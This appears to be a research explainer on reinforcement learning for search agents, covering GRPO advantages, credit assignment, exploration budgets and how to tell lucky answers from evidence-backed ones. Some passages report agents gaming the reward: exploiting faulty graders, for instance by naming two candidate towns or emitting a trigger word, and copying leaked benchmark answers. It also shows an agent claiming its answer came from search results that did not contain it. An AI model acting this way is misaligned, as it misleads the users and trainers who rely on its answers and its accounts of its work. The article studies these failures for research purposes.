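# Search agents, large exploration budgets and many routes to one answer: crediting the route in reinforcement learning

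## What is a search agent, and how is it trained?

A search agent is a language model that answers a question by sending queries to a search engine, reading the results and deciding what to look up next, until it gives a final answer. Developers train many of these agents with reinforcement learning. The agent attempts the same question several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. The score usually depends only on the final answer, so a correct answer based on evidence the agent found gets the same score as a lucky guess. A good deal of recent research aims to credit the route as well as the answer.

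The older way to connect a language model to a search engine is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches once and gives the passages to the model, which writes an answer. According to Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*, a search agent differs because it makes the decisions itself. It chooses when to search and what to ask, and it can try again if it judges the results poor. Developers got early agents to do this by prompting them or by training them to imitate worked examples. With reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error instead of from examples.

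### One question, step by step

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes a rollout (one complete attempt at a question, from the first token to the final answer) that shows the loop in its simplest form. The agent has to find the city and state where the singer behind the women's fragrance Curious was born. Researchers call this a multi-hop question because the agent has to find one fact, the singer, before it can look for the next, the birthplace.

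The model first writes that it needs to know who the singer is, then writes a query about the fragrance, enclosed between two markers. When the surrounding program detects the markers, it pauses the model, runs the query against Wikipedia and pastes the best passages into the text. One passage names Britney Spears. The model then searches for Spears's birthplace and receives a passage that gives McComb, Mississippi. It now has everything it needs to answer the question, but it sends a third query, for the location of McComb, and gets a passage about the town's population and railway history. It then answers "McComb, Mississippi", which is correct.

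Jin and colleagues interpret the third query as self-verification. That seems generous, since the query asks where McComb is and the previous passage had already named the state. They also trained a comparison model without a search engine. It mistook the singer for Beyoncé and answered Houston.

The rollout's route consists of the queries, the documents and the inferences that connect them. An agent could take another route to McComb, such as searching for celebrity perfumes or going straight to Spears because it remembers the advertisement.

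### The exploration budget

An agent's exploration budget is the limit developers set on how much it may try on one question. Developers usually measure it in turns, where a turn is one stretch of the model's own writing that ends in a search or an answer. Jin and colleagues allowed four actions, including the final answer, so the agent could make at most three queries before answering. Each query returned three passages, and the sequence could run to 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

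Budgets have grown much larger since then. *Dr.Credit* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, allows 20 turns and 32,768 tokens. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) lets an agent take up to 600 steps on each question of BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find on the web. That limit applies to testing a finished agent, while Search-R1's limit of four actions applied during training, so comparing the two overstates how much training budgets have grown.

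A run can end before it reaches its cap on steps or tool calls. In *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026), the cap is 100 steps, but an agent may answer sooner, and the system asks for an answer once the run has filled 90% of the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. The agent in *Rufus-Air* (2026) could make up to 200 tool calls per question but averaged about 75 on BrowseComp.

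A search budget can also be measured in tokens. When a long search fills the context window, some systems clear the history and start again from the original question. *Rufus-Air* attributes this "discard-all" strategy to the developers of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, and notes that it turns a token budget into repeated independent attempts. *Rufus-Air* reports results from a single attempt, to separate search skill from the effect of retrying. Developers can also run several agents on a question in parallel. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a BrowseComp score of 83.73% for a single agent and 86.57% for a multi-agent set-up.

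### The Search-R1 recipe

Search-R1, the recipe that Jin and colleagues published in 2025, is the common starting point for training. In *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call reinforcement learning with outcome rewards the dominant way to train these agents, and they use Search-R1 as their baseline.

The model answers each training question several times (five in the variant that later work mostly builds on), with some randomness in its choice of words so that the rollouts differ. The questions come from the public collections Natural Questions, which mostly needs one fact per question, and HotpotQA, which needs two or more. A program extracts the final answer from each rollout and scores it by exact match, giving 1 if the normalised answer equals the reference answer and 0 otherwise. "Houston" scores 0, and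 so does "McComb" on its own.

This is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is right. Its main attraction is that it takes little to set up. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* that the trainer needs questions, reference answers and a reliable check, but no expert demonstrations. The trainer also doesn't have to decide in advance what a good search for the fragrance would look like.

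Much of the text in a rollout comes from the search engine. Jin and colleagues therefore mask the retrieved passages from the loss, the quantity that training minimises, so that the update touches only tokens the model wrote. Without the mask, training would also push the model towards or away from the wording of the retrieved Wikipedia passages. For a model with 7 billion parameters, masking raised average exact match over seven question sets from 34.3% to 43.1%.

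The 43.1% compares with 30.4% for a model of the same size with a single retrieval, and 27.6% for a model trained with reinforcement learning but no search engine. So with a budget of four actions, a reward for final answers is enough to train an agent that benefits from search.

### From reward to update

A reward of 1 does not yet fix how hard to push. If all five rollouts were right, there is nothing to prefer among them. Trainers therefore convert rewards into advantages: how much better a rollout did than some baseline. Jin and colleagues mainly used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward from each point in the text. They also tested group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024) that dispenses with the critic and uses the other rollouts of the same question as the baseline:

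$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Suppose the agent produces the five rollouts below for the fragrance question. The group is invented, though the first route and the Houston answer follow the printed examples.

| Rollout | Route | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
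| 1 | Three queries, the last one useless; "McComb, Mississippi" | 1 | +1.22 |
| 2 | No query; "McComb, Mississippi" from memory | 1 | +1.22 |
| 3 | No query; "Houston" | 0 | −0.82 |
| 4 | Finds Spears, finds the birthplace passage; "McComb" | 0 | −0.82 |
| 5 | Follows the wrong perfume until the budget runs out | 0 | −0.82 |

If two of the five answers are right, the mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.4 × 0.6, about 0.49. A right rollout therefore gets (1 − 0.4) / 0.49 = +1.22 and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.4) / 0.49 = −0.82. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation gives +1.10 and −0.73, but the difference doesn't matter here.) A right rollout gets more when success is rarer, so a single right rollout in five would get +2. If all five are right or all five are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

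GRPO gives this one number to every token the model wrote in the rollout. The update makes those tokens more probable if the number is positive and less probable if it is negative. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain from changing any one token's probability, and a penalty keeps the model near its starting point. The objective averages over each rollout's tokens, so each token counts for less in a longer rollout, but all tokens within a rollout count equally. In rollout 1, the query that found the birthplace gets +1.22, and so does the unnecessary query about the location of McComb. Rollout 2 did not search, and its tokens also get +1.22. In rollout 4, the agent ran the two queries that matter, but both get −0.82 because the answer left out the state.

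Averaging over many rollouts is a reasonable defence of this, but it only removes noise. Training uses many thousands of rollouts, and a useless query should appear about equally often in right and wrong ones, so its credits and debits cancel out. Useful queries appear more often in the right ones, so they gain credit overall. This takes a lot of rollouts, and it doesn't correct the credit in rollout 2, where answering from memory did earn the reward.

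PPO can assign credit somewhat more finely, because the critic's prediction can change from token to token. On the 7-billion-parameter base model, Jin and colleagues got 43.1% with PPO and 35.0% with GRPO. On the instruction-tuned version, and on both versions of a smaller model, GRPO scored about one point higher than PPO. GRPO learned faster, but its reward collapsed in some longer runs. These GRPO results used groups of five, but on the 7-billion base model, groups of three and even of one scored higher. GRPO remains popular mostly because it needs no critic, which saves memory and avoids training a second model.

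### Credit assignment, and why length makes it harder

Deciding how much each step contributed to the reward is the credit assignment problem, and it is older than language models. The textbook answer is a step-level advantage:

$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$$

$V(s)$ is the reward the agent can expect from its present state, and $Q(s, a)$ is the reward it can expect after taking action $a$ there. The query for Spears's birthplace would score well by this measure, since a right answer is much more likely once the agent has that passage. The query about the location of McComb would score close to zero. Trainers don't know these expected rewards and have to estimate them, for instance by continuing many times from the same point or by using a learned critic.

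A process reward is a reward or correction that depends on the steps of the route. Process rewards for language models caught on in mathematics, where a separate model scores each line of a solution. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers up to July 2026, Zhang (2026) argues that such scoring is credit assignment, because it divides one final reward among the steps.

According to Zhang, giving every token the same credit is a crude approximation that works tolerably for short rollouts. A solution to a grade-school math problem takes one turn and 200 to 800 tokens. An agent that navigates websites takes 10 to 30 turns and up to 100,000 tokens, and one that repairs software can take more than 100 turns. Each rollout receives one score, however many actions it contains. Five Search-R1 rollouts yield five scores of 0 or 1 for at most 20 actions, while five rollouts of 75 tool calls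 each would yield five scores for 375 actions.

More turns almost certainly make the training signal noisier, but not by a fixed factor. In one passage of the survey, Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse at 100 turns than in a single turn. In a later and more reliable passage, he writes that variance follows no universal multiplier for length, because it also depends on the baseline and on how the actions vary together.

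Length is only one difficulty. Most steps in a long rollout are routine, and a few decisions determine the outcome, though their effect often becomes clear only afterwards. A query's value depends on what the search engine returns, so it can't be checked on the spot like a line of algebra. Returning to a decision to try another option is also harder, because a live web page may have changed in the meantime.

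Even with a full record of the rollout, it is hard to tell what caused a failure. The agent may have had the information it needed and chosen badly, or it may have had no way to get that information. It may also have run a sensible exploratory query that happened to find nothing. Zhang observes that most current methods do not distinguish between these cases.

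## When is a right answer reasoned out, and when is it chance?

In the fragrance example, the rollout that found the birthplace and the one that answered from memory both succeeded and got the same advantage. A trainer needs information about the route to tell them apart. Liu and colleagues record whether any search result in each rollout contained the reference answer. Combining this with whether the final answer was right gives four cases, and they print a real rollout for each.

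| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence found | Asked who wrote *A Theft*, the agent ran one search, got the Wikipedia article on the novel and answered "Saul Bellow". | Asked the colour of the cue ball in pool, the agent got a passage that mentions white cue balls and answered "red". |
| Evidence not found | Asked which way the Earth orbits the Sun, the agent got passages on the orbit's length and shape, but none on its direction, and answered "counterclockwise". | Asked for the screenwriter of *Abandoned*, the agent got articles on two films with similar titles and named the writer of one of them. The question meant a different work. |

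The cue ball rollout shows that an agent must do more than find the evidence. In *DetouR* (2026), a model that had every necessary page still answered only 43.8% of questions correctly on one multi-hop question set and 51.3% on another. An agent can also run out of turns. In another printed rollout, the agent was looking for a castle in a singer's birthplace and reached its five-turn limit just as it received a passage about Casa Loma, the right answer.

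In the most important case here, the question about the Earth's orbit, the agent's reply began "Based on the search results", although no result gave the direction. An agent's own account of where its answer came from is therefore poor evidence. Still, it would be odd to call the answer luck, since many textbooks give the direction and the model would very likely answer the same way if asked again. The bottom left cell of the table therefore includes both answers reliably recalled from memory and guesses, and telling them apart requires a closer look at the route.

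### Routes to a right answer

In the *A Theft* rollout, the agent based its answer on a fact it found in a search result. On a multi-hop question, an agent that follows the evidence also uses each fact to form its next query.

An agent can also recall an answer and then search for confirmation. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model examined, the information in more than half of the queries came from the model's own reasoning rather than from anything it had retrieved. The paper treats this as a failing, which is only partly fair. People often check half-remembered facts in an encyclopaedia, and doing so gives the answer a source. The problem arises when the agent looks only for confirmation and ignores evidence against its answer.

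An agent guesses when it settles on an answer that its information doesn't determine. Recall is different because the model has information about the fact, stored during training. The boundary is blurry, since a half-remembered name is partly recalled and partly guessed.

An agent can reach a right answer by chance when its errors cancel. Suppose a question asks whether two film directors had the same nationality. Both were French, but the agent reads about two British people with the same names and answers "yes". This is more likely when a question has few possible answers, and Liu and colleagues count about 6% of HotpotQA's training questions as yes-or-no. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that checks each reasoning step against a given text, 49.5% of the traces with at least one unfaithful step still ended in the correct answer. Not all of these were luck, because in some traces the model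 corrected its mistake in a later step.

Finally, an agent searching the open web may find the test it is being scored on. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes three degrees of leakage. In the mildest, URLs in the search results reveal a benchmark's name or a question number. A page may also contain the question's exact wording without the answer, which still narrows the search. In the worst case, the page contains both the question and its answer, so the agent can copy the answer without working it out.

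### A long search is not in itself luck

Finding an answer by testing candidates one by one isn't luck if the test proves the answer, though it can look like guessing. For example, one way to find a factor of 8,051 is to try prime numbers in order. The first 22 primes fail, and the 23rd, which is 83, divides it exactly. The division proves that 83 is a factor, so the earlier failures took time but don't weaken the result.

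*LiveBrowseComp* uses the same method to check that its questions have only one answer. Several language models produce a broad pool of candidate answers, and human verifiers check whether any candidate other than the reference satisfies every constraint in the question. If one does, the question is removed. A search agent can work this way too. Given a question that lists five properties of one person, it might consider forty people and reject each one who lacks a property. If it checks all five properties for the person it finally names, the answer is well founded.

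All of this depends on how well the test rejects wrong candidates. If a check wrongly passes one bad candidate in ten, about five will get through in a list of fifty. Some checks can't reject anything. *SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026) turned rollouts into graphs that link each query to the later queries and answers that used its results. In one rollout on a BrowseComp question, the agent connected the clues to Bruno Mars and the duo Silk Sonic without evidence, then kept collecting material about that candidate even though some of the results contradicted the question. The search was orderly and its graph scored well, but the answer was wrong. If the correct answer had been Bruno Mars, the same route would have reached it by chance.

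One of their comparisons supports the emphasis on testing. They measured how well two ways of counting a question's constraints predict whether the answer is right, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On BrowseComp, counting every constraint that appeared in any query scored 0.459, while counting only those on the main path of evidence to the answer scored 0.764. An agent gains little by searching for a clue if the result has no bearing on its answer.

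A long search is a poor reason to suspect that a right answer came by chance. MiroThinker, an agent built for long searches, ran a median of 103 queries per BrowseComp question, while an agent built on the general model Qwen3-32B ran 6. Sang and colleagues audited 100 rollouts in which the quality of the graph and the correctness of the answer disagreed. The short-search agent had 32 wrong answers with high-scoring graphs and one right answer with a low-scoring graph. MiroThinker had 3 such wrong answers and 10 such right ones. Across all five agents, the low-scoring right answers came mostly from excessive searching, such as a string of near-duplicate queries, and less often from unverified memory. A wasteful search can still end in a well-supported answer, so a score for the route should distinguish waste from lack of support.

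### Four tests, and where they disagree

Four tests help to separate these routes:

- Support: did the agent retrieve evidence for the answer in that rollout?
- Contribution: would the answer have come anyway, without the search?
- Repeatability: would the same policy (the agent with its present training) succeed again?
- Robustness: would the answer change if the facts did?

They often disagree. The verdicts below are inferences from how each route works, not measurements.

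| Route to a right answer | Support | Contribution | Repeatability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows evidence to an unfamiliar fact | Pass | Pass | Varies with the difficulty of the search | Pass |
| Recalls the answer, then confirms it | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass only if the agent would accept a contrary source |
| Answers from reliable memory | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Guesses between two candidates | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
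| Copies a leaked answer | Pass | Pass | Pass while the page is online | Fail |

Checking for support takes the least computation when a program only searches the retrieved text for the reference answer, as Liu and colleagues' program does. This check misses support for yes-or-no answers, which an agent has to infer from a passage. It can also accept a passage that contains the right string but doesn't support the answer. About 16% of their training questions have an accepted answer of four characters or fewer, and strings that short will sometimes appear by chance. Even in the cue ball example, the support is weak, because the passage about white cue balls describes kaisa, a different game from pool.

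A more elaborate checker doesn't necessarily help. *StepGap* (2026) looks for steps that the retrieved evidence doesn't support. It flagged a gap in 12 of 13 right answers (92%), which the paper calls "lucky-correct", and in 56 of 69 wrong answers (81%). A flag this common can't identify the lucky answers, and 13 right answers is a very small sample.

Researchers test what contributed to an answer by removing something and running the agent again, and the result depends on what they remove. With all tools removed, the model MiniMax M2.5 got 44.5% of BrowseComp questions right in at least one of four attempts. *LiveBrowseComp* then gave it a working search engine over a fixed library that lacked the supporting documents, and the figure fell to 8.0%.

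According to *LiveBrowseComp*, a robust agent should keep a plausible answer when the search finds no evidence for it. Someone who wants answers to be backed by evidence might prefer the agent to withdraw it. But the library still held documents chosen to mislead, and the scores alone don't show whether the agents withdrew right answers or replaced them with wrong ones.

Chance successes and shortcuts both look undeserved, but they differ in repeatability. A chance success is a right answer from a route that would not reliably lead to it. A shortcut, such as answering from memory, is a repeatable route to the reward that skips the work the task was meant to require. Running the agent again therefore reveals chance successes but not shortcuts.

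Where the rerun starts also matters. In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning at several points and sampled many continuations from each to estimate how the probability of every possible answer changed as the reasoning went on. In a "stable" success, the correct answer is the most likely one throughout. In a "rescue", it overtakes another answer along the way, and in a "detour", it loses its lead for a while and then regains it. "Fragile" successes come closest to luck, because the model gives the correct answer even though a different one was more likely at the end.

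The study covered mathematics and science questions without search, but its method would suit search agents. Suppose an agent finds an obscure page in one of twenty rollouts and reads it correctly. It will usually fail if rerun from the question, but succeed if rerun from the moment the page arrives. The agent was lucky to find the page, but its answer rests on evidence.

### The hidden-worlds experiment

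Robustness is hard to test on real questions because we can't change facts such as Britney Spears's birthplace. *Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) uses artificial questions instead. Each task gives the model a table of five candidates and asks whether exactly one qualifies. One field is marked "not supplied", which the instructions define as unknown, not false. The instructions also allow one call that would reveal the value. Each visible table has two hidden versions. In one, the missing value leaves the model's candidate as the only one that qualifies. In the other, a second candidate also qualifies, so the correct answer is that the table establishes no single winner. Making the call is the only way to determine which version applies.

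In August 2026, Bronder reported how the model Qwen3-32B handled 64 such cases. It obtained the evidence in 41, declined to name a winner in two, and named a winner without checking in the other 21. Of those 21 answers, eleven were right by accident and ten were wrong.

In a trace from the same line of experiments, the model noted that the missing field could change whether a second candidate qualified. It then dropped that candidate because it could not confirm the field as a "yes", and declared the other one the winner, although the instructions had ruled this out.

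A separate program identified all 21 unsupported answers without knowing the hidden values. It tried each possible value for the missing field and worked out the correct answer for each. If the correct answer changed, the model had needed the missing value, so the program requested it and gave the model another turn. The model then corrected all ten wrong answers and kept the eleven that had been right by chance. Correct answers rose from 54 to 64 out of 64, and supported ones from 43 to 64. The improvement came from the added evidence, since the model changed none of the 21 answers when Bronder gave it an extra turn with no new information.

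The tests give different results on the eleven lucky answers. The extra call did not change these answers, so a reward for the final answer would be the same with or without it. But the call turned a guess into a supported answer. It improved the final answer only in the other hidden version of the same table, where the same guess was wrong.

In a later run of 512 responses, the model gave 33 unsupported answers. For a cleaner comparison, Bronder continued each one in three ways, with tool replies that differed by a single character. The model withdrew all 33 answers when the reply contradicted them, and none when the reply supported them or gave no information. The 33 answers came from 31 task templates, each of which the model had attempted with two random seeds. For 29 of the 31 templates, only one of the seeds produced an unsupported answer, so whether the model checked was partly a matter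 of chance.

These numbers don't estimate rates for search agents in general. The near-even split between lucky and wrong answers reflects the paired design. Unsupported answers fell from a third of responses in the first run to about 6% in the later one, and a second model, Gemma 4, made the call in all 512 attempts. The tables were also far simpler than the web, where no program can list every possible value of a missing fact.

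### Lucky answers and faulty graders

Some undeserved rewards result from grader errors. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) defines a silent false positive as an incorrect response that the grader accepts. One of Ray's deliberately faulty graders takes the first number in a response as the answer to an arithmetic problem, so a response passes if its first number is right, even if its conclusion is a different number. A search agent could exploit a grader that accepts any reply containing the reference answer by replying "Either Houston, Texas, or McComb, Mississippi" when only one is correct.

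This problem differs from a right answer reached by a bad route, though both earn the same reward. A stricter grader would reject the reply with two towns, but any accurate grader of answers has to accept "McComb, Mississippi" even from an agent that guessed it, because the answer is correct.

### Does the route matter if the answer is right?

Someone who asks where a singer was born wants the name of the town, so if an agent is usually right, it's reasonable to ask why its developers should care how it got there. Rewarding results also leaves the agent free to find methods its designers didn't think of. MuZero, which learned from results and without human games, reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi. Grading its every move by conventional wisdom might well have held it back.

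The best-known case for the other side is *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a 2022 post by Stuhlmüller and Byun published by the research organisation Ought. They give two main reasons. Many important tasks, such as forecasts over decades, don't produce an outcome in time to train on. And where the outcome can be measured, a capable enough system will learn to game the measure. They point out that engineers had no record of earlier successes with the James Webb Space Telescope, but trusted it before launch because they understood its parts and its deployment plan.

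Ought also concedes that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any single metric, and that such systems replaced more structured ones in vision and language processing. In the comments, one reader worried that a fixed process could limit a model's creativity. Another doubted that a complex process is any easier to check than a system trained for a known outcome, and suggested that human supervision might be better used to specify the outcome. A third sided with Ought, arguing that a system trained only on outcomes may fail in situations unlike its training.

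*Thoughts on process-based supervision* describes a more modest version of the idea, from Holden Karnofsky, that aims only to avoid accidentally rewarding an AI for dangerous behaviour. Supervising the process also need not reduce performance. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* found that feedback on each step worked better than feedback on the final result, even when performance was measured by final results, though OpenAI cautioned that this might not carry over beyond mathematics.

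For search agents, the stronger argument for crediting the route is that answers can be checked against a reference only in training. A user can check a supported answer by opening its source, but has to repeat the search or trust the agent when the answer is unsupported.

*LiveBrowseComp* includes 335 questions that depend on facts less than 90 days old when the benchmark was built. Without tools, every model tested scored below 2%. With search, the models scored roughly 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although human searchers needed similar effort for both. Part of that drop may come from a difference in subjects, since the new questions also cover topics such as earthquake records and software vulnerabilities. Still, the drop is what one would expect if many of the successes on BrowseComp had depended on knowing the answer beforehand.

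The trainer can give both sides much of what they want by requiring only that the agent retrieve support for its final answer. The agent can still search in any order, try bad candidates and invent its own methods. Scoring the shape of the whole search is more restrictive and can penalize near-duplicate queries that led to a right answer. But even the lighter requirement makes the agent search for support for facts it already knows, such as the direction of the Earth's orbit. When their document collection doesn't contain the answer, Liu and colleagues accept an answer from memory as legitimate and exclude the rollout from the training update.

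## Why does a larger search budget produce more chance successes?

A larger exploration budget gives an agent more chances to find the right answer without evidence for it. But the agent submits only one answer, so it also needs some way to tell which of its tries was right. A simple model shows how much the number of tries and the ability to pick the right one each matter.

### The chance of at least one hit

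Suppose that each try hits the right answer by chance with probability $q$, that the tries are independent, and that the agent recognises a hit when it gets one. It then fails only if all $n$ tries miss, so it succeeds with probability

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If $q$ is 0.5%, roughly the chance of guessing a whole number between −100 and 100, the agent succeeds about 2% of the time with 4 tries and 39% of the time with 100. Some answers are easier to guess. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, calculated that a program that always answers "2" would be right on 2.69% of the problems in a widely used mathematics training set.

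An agent also succeeds by following evidence, and Wang and colleagues combine the two like this:

$$p = r + (1 - r)\,g$$

Here $r$ is the probability that the agent works the answer out, $g$ is the probability that it gets the answer some other way when it hasn't worked it out, and $p$ is its overall success rate. If an agent's evidence-led search succeeds 10% of the time, then with 4 tries chance adds 1.8 percentage points, about 15% of all its successes. With 100 tries, chance adds 35 points, or 78% of its successes. The overall success rate nearly quadruples, from 12% to 45%, but the agent is no better at finding evidence.

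That comparison overstates the share of chance successes at large budgets because it holds the success rate of evidence-led search at 10%, even though an agent with 100 tries can also read more documents. If that rate rose to 50%, chance would account for 28% of successes, which is nearly double the share at 4 tries but far below 78%.

The independence assumption is also wrong, and it can make the estimate too high or too low. It is too high when some questions are easier to guess than others. If $q$ is 1% for half the questions and zero for the rest, 100 tries succeed 32% of the time instead of 39%, because extra tries don't help on the questions that can't be guessed. The estimate is too low when an agent avoids repeating guesses. An agent that crosses off each of 200 equally likely candidates after trying it finds the right one within 100 tries 50% of the time.

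Wang and colleagues argue that search agents are prone to this problem because a larger budget opens more routes to the same answer. Their experiments don't test that claim, because they limited their agents to four searches per question and didn't vary the limit. They also group guesses with right answers that came after redundant searches, even though those answers may be well supported.

### Recognising a hit

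Suppose instead that the agent cannot recognise a correct answer. It generates 100 candidates, each with a 0.5% chance of being right, and submits one at random. Its chance of success is 0.5%, the same as if it had stopped after the first. The gain in the basic model came entirely from assuming that the agent knows when it is right.

Most real cases fall in between. The table below assumes that the filter passes every right candidate and some wrong ones, and that the agent submits one of the passing candidates at random.

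| Share of wrong candidates that pass | Chance success, 4 tries | Chance success, 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| All (no filter) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| One in ten | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| One in a hundred | 2.0% | 26% |
| None | 2.0% | 39% |

With a filter that passes one wrong candidate in ten, the agent's success rate can't exceed 4.8% however many tries it makes, because wrong candidates accumulate along with right ones. A larger budget helps a guessing agent much only if its filter passes very few wrong candidates.

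A perfect filter may amount to a proof, as in the factoring example, and then a hit isn't luck. A hit also isn't luck if the agent checked the candidate against retrieved documents that settle the question. It is still luck if the agent recognises the answer by other means. For example, the agent might get feedback from something that accepts only the right answer, or find a leaked copy. More often, probably, it judges a candidate plausible because the name is familiar and fits most of the clues. The 78% figure applies only to these kinds of recognition. A plausibility filter is also likely to be crude, which puts it nearer the second row of the table than the last.

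*When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (Dong and Shigida, 2026) tested language models on 216 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces, whose judge accepts or rejects each program. The study compared three ways to spend up to two dollars per problem: repeated independent attempts, a single run of an agent that could write, run and debug code, and three shorter agent runs. At any given cost, the independent attempts solved the most problems. This comparison relies on the judge, because a problem counted as solved if any one attempt passed.

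They also prove a rule for spending a large budget in that situation: choose the method with the highest value of

$$\frac{-\ln(1-p)}{c}$$

where $p$ is the method's chance of success and $c$ is its cost per attempt. Applied to the example above, the rule gives an uncomfortable result. An evidence-led search that succeeds 10% of the time is worth about 21 guesses at 0.5% each. If it costs more than 21 guesses, an agent with a reliable judge does better by guessing.

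A search agent normally gets no feedback on whether an answer is correct while it works. In training, however, the reward program marks the final answer of every rollout, so each rollout is another chance for a lucky guess to be rewarded, even if the agent can't tell that the guess is correct. If each rollout has a 0.5% chance of a lucky answer, eight rollouts produce at least one lucky success on 3.9% of the questions the agent can't otherwise answer, and 16 rollouts do so on 7.7%. The number of rollouts is therefore also a search budget, and raising it produces more chance successes even when each rollout makes only one guess.

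### Why a rare success gets the largest push

GRPO's larger advantage for rarer successes has a simple form. If a fraction $p$ of the group is right and every reward is 0 or 1, the advantage of a right rollout is

$$A^{+} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

Wang and colleagues credit this form to Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. A wrong rollout gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. In a group of eight, that works out as follows:

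| Right rollouts | Advantage of each right one | Advantage of each wrong one | Total push on the right ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |

In a group of eight rollouts, a lone success gets seven times the advantage that each success gets when seven rollouts are right. In a group of 16, a lone success has an advantage of 3.87. The clipping rule doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't change the advantage.

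The lone success gets the hardest push of any single rollout, but its question doesn't dominate training, as the last column shows. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) derives that a question's total push on its successes is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is greatest when half the rollouts succeed.

Rare successes receive the largest advantages in training, but they are also the most likely to be lucky. Giving them extra weight is often sensible. If one rollout in eight solves a hard mathematics problem, it probably contains a step the others missed, and training should make that step more common. The same goes for a search agent that finds an obscure but decisive page. But suppose a rollout that fails to find the evidence still has a 2% chance of a lucky answer. Then about 2% of successes are lucky on a question that evidence-led search answers half the time, compared with 66% on a question that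 it answers 1% of the time.

### Noise and repeatable shortcuts

A large advantage for a lucky guess doesn't by itself teach an agent to guess. Suppose half of the rollouts on a question guess and are right 2% of the time, while the other half follow evidence and are right 10% of the time. The overall success rate is 6%, so a lucky guess gets an advantage of +3.96 and a missed guess gets −0.25. But guesses miss 49 times for every hit, so over many rollouts their advantage averages −0.17, while that of evidence-led searches averages +0.17. Training therefore favours evidence-led search, and later misses cancel the noise from any one lucky guess.

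The result changes if the guessing half can test 100 candidates and recognise a hit. Guessing then succeeds 39% of the time, and its average advantage is +0.34, against −0.34 for following evidence. Each hit still depends on luck, but trying a hundred candidates reliably yields above-average reward, so training reinforces this shortcut. In this example, the change comes at 22 tries, the smallest number at which guessing succeeds more than 10% of the time.

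Experiments with faulty graders support the distinction. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of grading errors, most of them in mathematics and code, and found that random errors mainly slow learning. When Lv and colleagues had the grader reverse the rewards on 40% of the questions, a model with 7 billion parameters still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct.

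Grader errors do much more damage when the model can trigger them at will. Egashira and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic tasks with a grader that wrongly rewarded the word "python". The model ended with 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it, because the advantage was too small. Their results suggest that a trigger's danger depends on how much reward it earns and how often the model already produces it before training.

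This evidence applies to search agents only by analogy, because a lucky right answer isn't a grading error. Gupta and Joshi also note that nobody has yet published a training study of graders for agents, and that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

Luck also does not always average out in practice, where training ends after a fixed number of steps and a penalty keeps the model near its starting point. Under those conditions, El Mansouri and colleagues found that random reward reversals lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model, though they had left out clipping, which may explain part of the loss. The effect also depends on whether the errors affect whole groups or individual rollouts. Plesner and colleagues found that reversing rewards for up to 15% of whole groups kept the best result within 2 points of a clean run, but reversing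 them for only 10% of individual rollouts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Lucky guesses are more like the individual reversals, because each one affects a single rollout in a group.

Small groups of rollouts make the noise worse. A question may appear only once in training, with eight rollouts. If one succeeds by luck, training may never include the misses that would have offset it on that question, so the correction has to come from other questions.

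The correction fails altogether when the evidence doesn't exist. Suppose four of the eight rollouts guess, while the other four search properly for a document that the library doesn't contain. If one guess is correct, the four guessing rollouts get a total advantage of +1.51 and the four searching ones get −1.51. If no guess is correct, all eight rollouts fail and GRPO makes no update, so training on such a question can only encourage guessing or leave it unchanged.

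GRPO's two normalisations add to the problem. Dividing by the standard deviation shifts weight towards lopsided groups. The successes in a group with one right rollout in eight get 66% of the total push they would get in an evenly split group, compared with 44% without the division. Averaging over each rollout's tokens favours short guesses, since a guess of 200 tokens gets ten times as much push per token as a supported answer of 2,000 tokens with the same advantage. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops both normalisations.

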